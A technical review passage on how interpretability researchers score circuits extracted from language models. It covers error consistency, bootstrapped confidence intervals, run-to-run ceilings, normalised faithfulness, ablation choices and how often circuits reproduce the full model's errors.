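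Qian and colleagues reanalysed responses to line drawings and found low kappas where people and networks differed widely in accuracy. They concluded that this difference explains at least part of the low error consistency between people and networks. They also found that the original experimenters' method of converting the networks' 1,000 labels into 16 categories raised the kappas between networks, because it made the networks favour the same categories. A circuit could likewise score well by reproducing the full model's general preference for one answer, without reproducing what makes the model fail on particular items.

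### How many items a score needs

Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in a score. They draw $N$ items at random with replacement from the original $N$, keeping the two models' outcomes on each item together, and recompute kappa. They repeat this many times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. Chance agreement has to be recomputed for every draw because it depends on the models' accuracies, which also vary from sample to sample. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Cohen's original formula for the interval is wrong, though many publications still use it.

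Before collecting data, researchers can plan an experiment by generating outcomes from the copying model instead. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. For the 0.56 in the example, a corrected large-sample formula still gives an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.64 with 1,000 questions.

High accuracy widens the confidence interval for kappa because most of the information comes from errors. It also biases kappa downwards. If a model makes no errors in a sample, kappa is 0 or undefined, and a model with 99% accuracy makes no errors in about 37% of samples of 100 items. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 items per model and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against going above 90%. Adding items is easy when both systems are neural networks. Lowering the accuracy is harder because it requires more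 difficult items, which may no longer test the behaviour that a circuit is supposed to explain.

For error agreement, the sample size is the number of errors the full model makes. The example's 45 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%. GPT-2 small makes only about nine errors per 1,000 prompts on the indirect object task, so a 1,000-prompt test would give almost no information about error agreement. The 884 errors that Zhang and colleagues collected are enough to estimate error agreement to within about 3 percentage points.

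#### Testing against chance

To test whether an observed kappa could be due to chance, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of independent models. Since the true accuracies are uncertain, each simulation first draws a plausible accuracy for each model, based on its counts of right and wrong answers, and then generates outcomes for $N$ items. The p-value is the share of simulated kappas at least as far from zero as the observed one. For two independent models with equal accuracy, kappa usually falls within about 0.15 of zero on 160 items, and within 0.06 on 1,000.

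Passing this test is weak evidence that a simplified model resembles the full model, because unrelated models can also pass it if they tend to fail on the same hard items. Comparing the simplified model with a control student is still a more demanding test.

When two simplified models answer the same items, bootstrapping the difference between their scores can test whether one scores reliably higher. Each resample uses the same items for both models, which gives a tighter interval for the difference. Athreya and Malladi note that checking whether the models' separate confidence intervals overlap is too conservative in this case.

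#### Two rankings reanalysed

Klein and colleagues applied these methods to Model-vs-Human, a benchmark that compares 52 image networks with people on 17 kinds of distorted pictures. Each condition contains only 160 to 640 images, and usually four to six people took part. The benchmark averages kappa over people, conditions and distortions, so they bootstrapped the entire calculation. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, but each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

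They also compared the original ranking with 10,000 resampled ones using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks in the same order minus the share in reverse order. The average tau was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The broad ranking is fairly stable, but the order of networks with similar scores is not.

Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human data for part of its behavioural score. Its operators had not stored the networks' individual responses, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model. The networks' real accuracies were also unknown, so they assumed a mid-range accuracy for each, which makes the results estimates. The top network kept its place, but any of the top ten could have been second.

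### The full model's agreement with itself

A kappa of 1 is a fair target only if the full model would get the same questions right and wrong each time it ran. Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, measured this variation in six models that accept images. Each picture showed a spiral with eight dots of different colours, and the model had to list the colours in order along it. The researchers ran each model three times on 300 pictures and compared the runs in pairs.

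| Model | Kappa between runs | Same wrong sequence when both runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.96 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 56.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.64 | 41.7% |

Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so these repeated sequences are very unlikely to be coincidences. Hong and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely systematic. But a perfect copy of Kimi K3 that sampled its answers in the same way would score only about 0.64. Since Kimi K3 was right on about half the pictures, this score implies that the copy would repeat the exact wrong sequence on only about a third of its errors. A copy of GLM-4.6V would do so on about 73%.

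The choice of pictures inflates these kappas. The 300 pictures came in three levels of difficulty, and Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 91% on the easiest to 9% on the hardest. If, within each level, every picture had been equally hard and outcomes had been independent from run to run, kappa would still have been about 0.46 for Kimi K3 and about 0.64 for GLM-4.6V. A ceiling measured on one mixture of easy and hard items therefore should not be applied to a different mixture.

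#### Variation without sampling

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable token every time, but its answers can still vary between runs. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran the language model Qwen3-8B twice at temperature zero on 200 maths problems, and 15 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several requests together. In a separate test, 8% of outcomes changed with 64 requests in progress at once and 2% with one at a time. Xu and colleagues got more stable results by sampling 128 answers per problem, with only one problem changing between solved and unsolved. They first counted a problem as solved if at least half its answers were right, and changed that verdict only if the share later fell below 41% or reached 59%.

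The ceiling can also be close to 1. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of 77 questions from the American law school admission test. Circuit experiments that pick whichever of a few candidates has the highest logit should be almost perfectly repeatable, unless the ablation draws its replacement values at random.

#### Retrained models

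Retraining a network from a different random start changes many of its errors. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained image networks repeatedly with the same method. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, pairs of these networks gave different labels to 5.9% of the pictures that one network classified correctly, but to 44.8% of those it got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the figures were 2.6% and 53.8%. Error agreement was therefore only about 55% on ImageNet and 46% on CIFAR-10, although the networks' accuracies were almost identical.

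Some errors persist through retraining. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model with 35 errors on 1,000 test items. Across twelve training runs with saved predictions, 18 items were wrong every time, and all 18 were among those 35. A different random seed could correct the other 17.

Sampling noise can make retraining look more disruptive than it is. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labelled problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers for each. Labels from two separately trained models overlapped by 0.751 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either). Repeating the procedure on one unchanged model gave only 0.798, so sampling alone could produce about 81% of the apparent disagreement between trainings.

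A circuit or a compressed copy comes from one particular trained network, so the natural ceiling on its agreement with that network is the network's agreement with itself on a second run. Agreement between retrained networks is a useful lower benchmark. If a compressed copy matches the original's errors no better than a retrained network does, it has kept little of what was specific to the original.

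### Reporting a score relative to the ceiling

To put a score in context, experimenters can run the full model several times on the same items and average the kappas between pairs of runs. They then average the simplified model's kappa over the same runs and divide:

$$\text{relative score}=\frac{\kappa(\text{simplified},\text{full})}{\kappa(\text{full},\text{full rerun})}$$

A kappa of 0.48 would be 75% of a ceiling of 0.64, but only 50% of a ceiling of 0.96. For error agreement, the ceiling is the share of one run's errors that another run repeats exactly. Athreya and Malladi use agreement between people as a similar ceiling. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Among the 30 models that were more accurate than people but fell below this kappa, the median was 78% of it. Kappa for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so an average ceiling can hide a lot of variation.

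A simplified model that always gives the same answer to an item can match the full model more often than two runs of the full model match each other, so agreement between runs is not a strict maximum. If the full model fails on an item 90% of the time, two of its runs have matching outcomes 82% of the time, but a simplified model that always fails on that item matches 90% of the time. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts the problems on which training will improve a model, therefore sets the ceiling at the square root of the agreement between runs. A between-run kappa of 0.64 would give a ceiling of 0.80.

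If both models vary between runs, the ceiling on their agreement is the square root of the product of their self-agreements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives an example in which two measurements have self-agreements of 0.80 and 0.90, so they cannot be expected to agree beyond 0.85. These formulas were developed for correlations, but they also hold for error consistency when the two models are equally accurate and their runs are independent.

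Dividing by a low ceiling also magnifies the noise in the score. Reports should therefore give the raw kappa, the ceiling and the relative score together, with an interval from a bootstrap that recomputes all three on the same resampled items. A relative score clearly above 1 means that an assumption behind the ceiling has failed, not that the simplified model is better than a perfect copy.

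## How circuits are usually scored

Researchers who propose a circuit usually summarise its quality in one number, normalised faithfulness. It places the circuit on a scale between the full model and an empty circuit, in which ablation replaces the activity of every component:

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. The score $m$ is an average over prompts, most often of the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. $F$ is 1 if the circuit's average equals the full model's, and 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one.

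An invented example with four prompts shows what information averaging can lose. A positive logit difference means a right answer, and the empty circuit's average logit difference is 0.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit X | Circuit Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $F$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Circuit X falls 5 short of the full model on prompt 1 and exceeds it by 2, 1 and 2 on prompts 2, 3 and 4. These deviations cancel, so X gets a perfect $F$ of 1. X also has the same accuracy as the full model, but it gives different answers on two of the four prompts and does not make the full model's one error. Circuit Y's answer differs from the full model's only on prompt 4, but Y gets a worse $F$ of 1.5.

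Values above 1 are common. On the indirect object task, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.486 for circuits found by one automatic method. A circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2 small's Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how a small model processes ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". Their circuits for two kinds of sentence had faithfulness of 0.20 and 3.48, and they took both values as signs that important parts were missing. A value near 1 is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the hand-built indirect object circuit reached 0.956 in Zhang and colleagues' tests but repeated only about 15% of the full model's errors.

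Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging would give circuit X a score of 0.48, but it does not solve the problem, because the ratio becomes enormous wherever the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found single prompts with scores of tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes most poor scores on single prompts to the way the measure behaves, not to missing connections. Many of the full model's errors are near-ties, so the ratio is least reliable on the prompts where the full model tends to fail.

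Averaging the squared differences avoids both cancellation and division. By that measure, circuit Y (1.5) is much closer to the full model than circuit X (8.5).

### Doing the task or matching the model

Whether circuit Y's extra right answer is a merit depends on what the circuit is for. *MIB* observed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help the model do a task, and finding every component with a strong effect on the model's behaviour, including those that make it worse.

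The first goal supports a modest claim about how GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, which doesn't require explaining every time it picks the wrong one. The errors may have many unrelated causes, and a circuit that included them all might be too large to study. Hanna and Mueller annotated 65 and 155 features by hand for their two circuits, and found that bringing faithfulness close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features. They argued that the most influential features were enough to answer their questions. Miller and colleagues make a similar allowance for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. It scored badly under one ablation, but its discoverers had only wanted to find where the recall happens.

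One argument for scoring circuits by how well they match the model is that many circuit papers claim to explain the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that this behaviour includes its mistakes. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adds that attackers and optimisation processes are good at finding rare inputs, so a description that holds only on average is a poor basis for safety guarantees.

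Performing the task well and matching the full model's behavior are both legitimate aims for a circuit, but they need different tests. A circuit that outperforms the full model does not match its behavior. That match is necessary for anyone using the circuit to predict or diagnose what the full model will do.

### Two areas over circuit size

*MIB* gives each aim its own score. Circuit-finding methods generally rank a network's connections by importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. That choice can reverse which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a standard model with an adversarially trained one on the indirect object task. The standard model needed the smaller circuit at a faithfulness target of 70%, but at 95% it needed 16,000 connections, while the adversarially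 trained model needed 2,000.

*MIB* therefore measures $F$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-F(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of $F$, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. If $F$ were 1.2 over half the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for a method that matched the full model throughout. CMD would be 0.2.

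Large circuits dominate both areas, because half the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 50% would still get a CMD of 0.75, since $F$ must reach 1 when every connection is present. Randomly chosen connections scored 0.75 for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. The circuits a person might hope to understand have fewer than 1% of the connections, so they cover less than 1% of the range.

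CMD and CPR can favour different methods. A method that trains directly to preserve the full model's outputs was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR. However, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a combination of several methods that led the leaderboard on both.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods that correctly identify components with a strong negative effect, because including these components early lowers $F$ and raises CMD. The objection has some force when CMD is used to rank methods, but less when it is used to judge a particular circuit, since a circuit with a low $F$ does behave differently from the full model, whatever the reason.

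CMD takes the absolute value only after averaging over prompts, which is a more serious limit for comparing mistakes. An $F$ above 1 at one size can no longer offset an $F$ below 1 at another, but opposite deviations on different prompts still cancel. Circuit X would therefore add nothing to CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour, but defines it as comparing how strongly the circuit and the model prefer the correct answer. Two systems can have the same average preference and still fail on different prompts.

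*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a stricter alternative called hard faithfulness, which checks on each prompt whether the circuit and the full model choose the same token. Its demonstration includes only prompts that the full model answered validly, so the score there measures agreement on correct answers and doesn't test whether the circuit reproduces the full model's errors.

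### How much the ablation changes the score

In 2024 Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same one. Among other things, the studies differed in which replacement values they used, whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and whether they treated each position in the text separately.

These choices can greatly change a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues retested it, they got scores above 100% with some combinations of choices and below 0% with others. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, while ablating at every position lowered it. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at specific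 positions tested their hypothesis most closely. That method gave a median score well over 100%. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

A tiny network compiled from a known program shows that there is no single correct way to ablate. The network computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Resampling that connection's values from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary. It appears essential if its values are replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

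Later studies have confirmed this sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and found that $F$ was 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved, rather than only the connections a method had selected, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

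A score that depends on the ablation could still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of equally large circuits. They measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, mistakes included, and checked whether a faithfulness score based on KL divergence preferred the better one. Among circuits from four automatic methods, it preferred the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They also made pairs by editing published circuits. On the greater-than task, where the model must complete a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1741 with a later year, the rate for these pairs was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% with zeros. (For this task they counted any later year as a right answer instead of requiring the full model's answer.)

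Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive during ablation. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. But their own standard of good behaviour also relies on resampling, so the error rates measure disagreement with one reasonable test rather than with a known true ranking.

### Looking for the worst cases

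uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit and its full model differ most. For each of three published circuits they ran a million pairs of prompts, one to answer and one to supply the replacement activity, and calculated the KL divergence between the two output distributions. In the matched pairs below, the two prompts differ only in the details relevant to the task, as in the original circuit studies. In the free pairs, any prompt could supply the replacements.

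| Task | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum | Free: mean | Free: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

One of the worst matched pairs comes from the Python task. The prompt opens with this function:

`def date(self, options, result, context, user, tag, error):`

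The documentation under it describes `context`, then `user`, and stops where the name of the next argument belongs. The right answer is `tag`. The full model chose `tag` with a logit of 22.25, far ahead of its second choice, `tags`, at 16.94. The replacement activity came from a prompt with a slightly different function:

`def date(self, options, result, port, shape, new, error):`

With that activity outside the circuit, the circuit's first choice was `result` and its second was `error`. The KL divergence was 8.73. The full model gave `tag` about 200 times the probability of its second choice, so the two were not close. Both of the circuit's choices appear in both functions, whereas `tag` appears only in the first, so the circuit may lack something that the full model uses to distinguish which arguments belong in this place.

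The free pairs are harder to interpret. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the Python task used the same replacement prompt, which contained an argument called `file`. The circuit usually output `file` even though the prompt it was completing had no such argument. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso infer that components outside the circuit sometimes play a strong role. But the replacement also inserted misleading information, and Li and Janson warned that this kind of damage does not reflect what a component contributes.

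The greater-than circuit performed best. The indirect object circuit performed particularly badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This remains a guess, because the prompts used only eight gifts and a basketball also appeared among the worst cases.

Worst-case KL divergence mostly identifies cases that the full model gets right and the circuit gets wrong. The full model was right in all ten of the worst matched pairs listed for the indirect object task, and in all ten for the Python task. The divergence is largest when the full model is confident in an answer to which the circuit assigns a low probability. It is much smaller when the full model makes an error with low confidence and the circuit corrects it, so such a case is unlikely to appear on the list.

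Sampling can put a limit on how common large divergences are, but it cannot establish the true maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 independent samples has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably stay within a set tolerance of the full model. The proof covers every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to some chosen examples, but only for one fixed set of replacement values.

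### Statistical tests

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised tests that supply a comparison and applied them to four circuits found in trained models and two built into synthetic models.

Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the inputs. All four discovered circuits failed. The indirect object circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of inputs, and the others outscored their full models on 10% or fewer.
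- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the rest of the network should retain no information about how well the full model does on each input. Only the circuit for induction, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passed.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing a randomly added one. The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed, and about 20% and 50% of their connections could go with little effect on faithfulness.

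The equivalence test shares a weakness with $F$. It counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but doesn't measure by how much or check whether their answers match, so a circuit could pass while differing on every input. It also does not work for an exact copy, which never outscores the original.

Shi and colleagues added two less demanding tests that compare circuits with random ones, and scored faithfulness by squared differences, which cannot cancel. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model. Ablating any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than ablating random connections outside it. The published circuits therefore captured something real, though they fell short of the ideal. Oddly, for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage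 than ablating the circuit alone. This happened with replacements from a paired prompt but not with zeros, and Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit cannot be judged by ablation damage alone.

### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

These tests all rely on the assumption that the examples in a task share one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined that assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first deliberately combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to recall what a given box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits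 on their own tasks. Of its connections, 98% were in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then made 32 variants of four ordinary tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object prompts or by changing which item in a list the question asks about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

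Makou and colleagues got a different result when they varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In every model but the smallest, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Both studies' results can hold, since replacing common words with rare ones may leave the computation unchanged while a longer list or a third person changes it. The results also suggest that transfer is a better test of a shared mechanism than overlap. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

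Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for every group. Their method separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, but for the other pairs it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. They also point out that averaging over a dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of indirect object prompts wrong, so a mechanism that operates mainly on the prompts it gets wrong would barely affect the average.

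## How often circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits that score well on average also repeat the full model's mistakes. On the indirect object task with mean ablation, their four kinds of circuit reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2 small's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Results on other tasks were more mixed.

### Tasks and numbers of errors

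Error agreement can only be measured on tasks the model gets wrong reasonably often. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because GPT-2 small's top answer is always correct, and they dropped two *MIB* tasks with only five and seven errors in their test sets. This left eight combinations of task and model. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, divided into an easy set and a challenging set.

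| Task | Full model | Test prompts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 100,000 | 884 (0.9%) |
| Python documentation | Four-layer attention-only model | 10,000 | 3,536 (35.4%) |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 586 | 122 (20.8%) |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 2B | 586 | 237 (40.4%) |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 586 | 271 (46.2%) |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,188 | 91 (7.7%) |
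| ARC-Easy | Gemma-2 2B | 1,188 | 261 (22.0%) |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

For the indirect object task, the circuits were run on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct prompts, and the results were then weighted to restore the original proportions. The error counts for the other models are much smaller. With 56 errors, an error agreement of 50% has a 95% interval of about 13 percentage points either way.

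On the first two tasks, they compared three kinds of ablation: mean, resample and optimal, which uses constants learned to match the full model's output. On the *MIB* tasks, they used activity from a paired prompt as the replacement. For a science question, the paired prompt had the same options labelled with numbers instead of letters. For subtraction, it contained random numbers.

### Where the circuits came from

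Researchers found two of the circuits manually. For indirect objects, Zhang and colleagues used the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found by searching for heads whose replacement changed the average logit difference. For Python documentation, they used eight heads from *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which reports that its circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

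The other circuits came from three automatic methods, each of which selects connections between components:

- **ACDC** tries removing one connection at a time. If the removal raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays out.
- **EAP-IG**, introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), estimates the effect of every connection from gradients instead of removing each in turn. Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients at five steps between the paired prompt and the real one, and kept the connections with the largest estimated effects.
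- **Edge Pruning**, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, attaches an adjustable gate to every connection. Training pushes most gates shut while keeping the output close to the full model's, and a threshold then turns each gate fully on or off.

Zhang and colleagues ran all three methods with the KL divergence from the full model as the target. None of them used the correct answers, so the target did not explicitly reward a circuit for correcting the model.

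The circuits differ greatly in size. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached a normalised faithfulness $F$ of 0.85 on separate prompts under resampling. On the indirect object task, the EAP-IG circuit had 6,498 connections, a fifth of those in GPT-2 small, while the Edge Pruning circuits had 256 to 268, depending on the random seed. The ACDC circuit had 402. Differences between the methods' results may therefore partly reflect circuit size.

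### Results for indirect objects

Each cell gives correct agreement followed by error agreement.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% | 100.0% / 10.0% |
| ACDC | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% | 99.7% / 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% | 99.8% / 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% / 11.4% | 93.7% / 17.6% | 99.2% / 15.2% |

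Under mean ablation, the manual circuit repeats only about 134 of the 884 errors that GPT-2 small makes on 100,000 prompts, despite its high $F$ of 0.956. It corrects the other 750 and makes about 496 new errors on the 99,116 prompts that the model gets right. The two therefore differ on about 1,250 prompts, for an overall agreement of 98.8%. A short program that prints whichever name is not repeated agrees with the model slightly more often, on 99.1% of prompts.

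Error consistency shows the problem more clearly. The circuit makes about 630 errors in total, so its accuracy is 99.4%, a little higher than the full model's 99.1%. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would have matching outcomes on 98.50% of prompts. The observed figure is 98.75%, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.9875-0.9850}{1-0.9850}\approx 0.17$$

The small difference in accuracy does not explain this low score, since two models with these accuracies could reach 0.83.

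The manual circuit still repeats 15.2% of the full model's errors, far more than the 0.6% or so expected if their errors were independent. But a circuit can also repeat more of the full model's errors simply by making more errors overall. A coin toss between the two names would repeat 50% of them, more than almost every circuit in the table, while keeping only 50% of the correct choices. The manual circuit's 40.6% under resampling is less impressive because its new errors also increased, from about 500 to about 8,700 per 100,000 prompts.

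A small test can miss a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's wrong answers. Geng and colleagues tested a version of the manual circuit on 100 prompts under resampling, and it gave the full model's answer 99.00% of the time. GPT-2 small makes about one error in a random sample of that size, so a high score shows only that the circuit reproduces correct answers.

### Results for Python documentation

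This task is a more demanding test of whether a circuit repeats the full model's errors, because the full model is wrong on more than a third of the prompts and can output any of 13 wrong arguments.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 8 heads | 77.1% / 35.8% | 47.2% / 38.9% | 81.6% / 42.5% |
| ACDC, 129 connections | 67.7% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 56.3% | 83.4% / 41.5% |
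| ACDC, 52 connections | 74.8% / 37.2% | 59.0% / 42.0% | 78.9% / 39.1% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | 65.6% / 69.4% | 66.3% / 66.3% | 89.9% / 60.0% |

Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit repeated 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Chance cannot explain this many identical errors. An equally accurate circuit that picked its wrong answers at random from the 13 wrong arguments would repeat at most about 4% of the model's errors. If the circuit and the full model both picked wrong answers only from the other five arguments in the function, the figure would still be at most about 12%. Automatic methods can therefore find circuits that contain much of what produces a model's errors.

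However, this circuit is a poor copy of the full model, because it fails to reproduce a third of the model's correct answers. The circuit is a better copy with optimal ablation, reproducing 89.9% of the model's correct answers and 60.0% of its wrong ones.

The gap between a circuit's correct agreement and its error agreement can shrink without much improvement in error agreement. The manual circuit's correct agreement is 41.3 points higher than its error agreement under mean ablation, but only 8.2 points higher under resampling. Most of that change comes from a 30-point drop in correct agreement, since error agreement rose by only three points.

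$F$ ranks these two circuits in the opposite order. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit scores an almost perfect 1.017 and the EAP-IG circuit scores 0.651. Yet the manual circuit gives the full model's answer on about 62% of all prompts, and the EAP-IG circuit does so on about 67%.

### Results for larger models

For the *MIB* tasks, Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of ten sizes. On ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3% of the full model's correct choices and 54.4% of its errors. A circuit with 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 80.0% of the correct choices and 54.9% of the errors. These circuits reproduced a larger share of errors than those on the indirect object task, but a much smaller share of correct choices.

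Results from Bhaskar and colleagues allow a rough check on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. The researchers asked it to evaluate expressions such as "(True or (not True)) and False". The prompt contained only an instruction in one setting and three worked examples in the other. They found a separate circuit for each setting, with 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3.87 million connections.

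| | Instruction only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's accuracy | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit's accuracy | 79.25% | 87.25% |
| Same answer | 90.00% | 91.25% |

If every answer was either True or False, these figures determine how often the model and the circuit were both wrong. With the instruction alone, the model was wrong on 18% of expressions and both were wrong on 14.4%, so error agreement was about 80%. With worked examples, it was about 69%. Correct agreement was 92% with the instruction alone and 94% with worked examples. Any answers other than True or False would lower error agreement, but not below 60% and 37%, respectively.

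These circuits keep less than 0.04% of the model's connections, yet they seem to repeat far more of its errors than the indirect object circuits do. Making a circuit small therefore does not always lead to low error agreement. One possible reason is that CodeLlama-13B often fails on this task, so its errors come from the main computation rather than from rare interference with it. A general preference for answering "True" or "False" could also produce many shared errors. Neither explanation has been tested.

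### Errors are rare in the data used to find circuits

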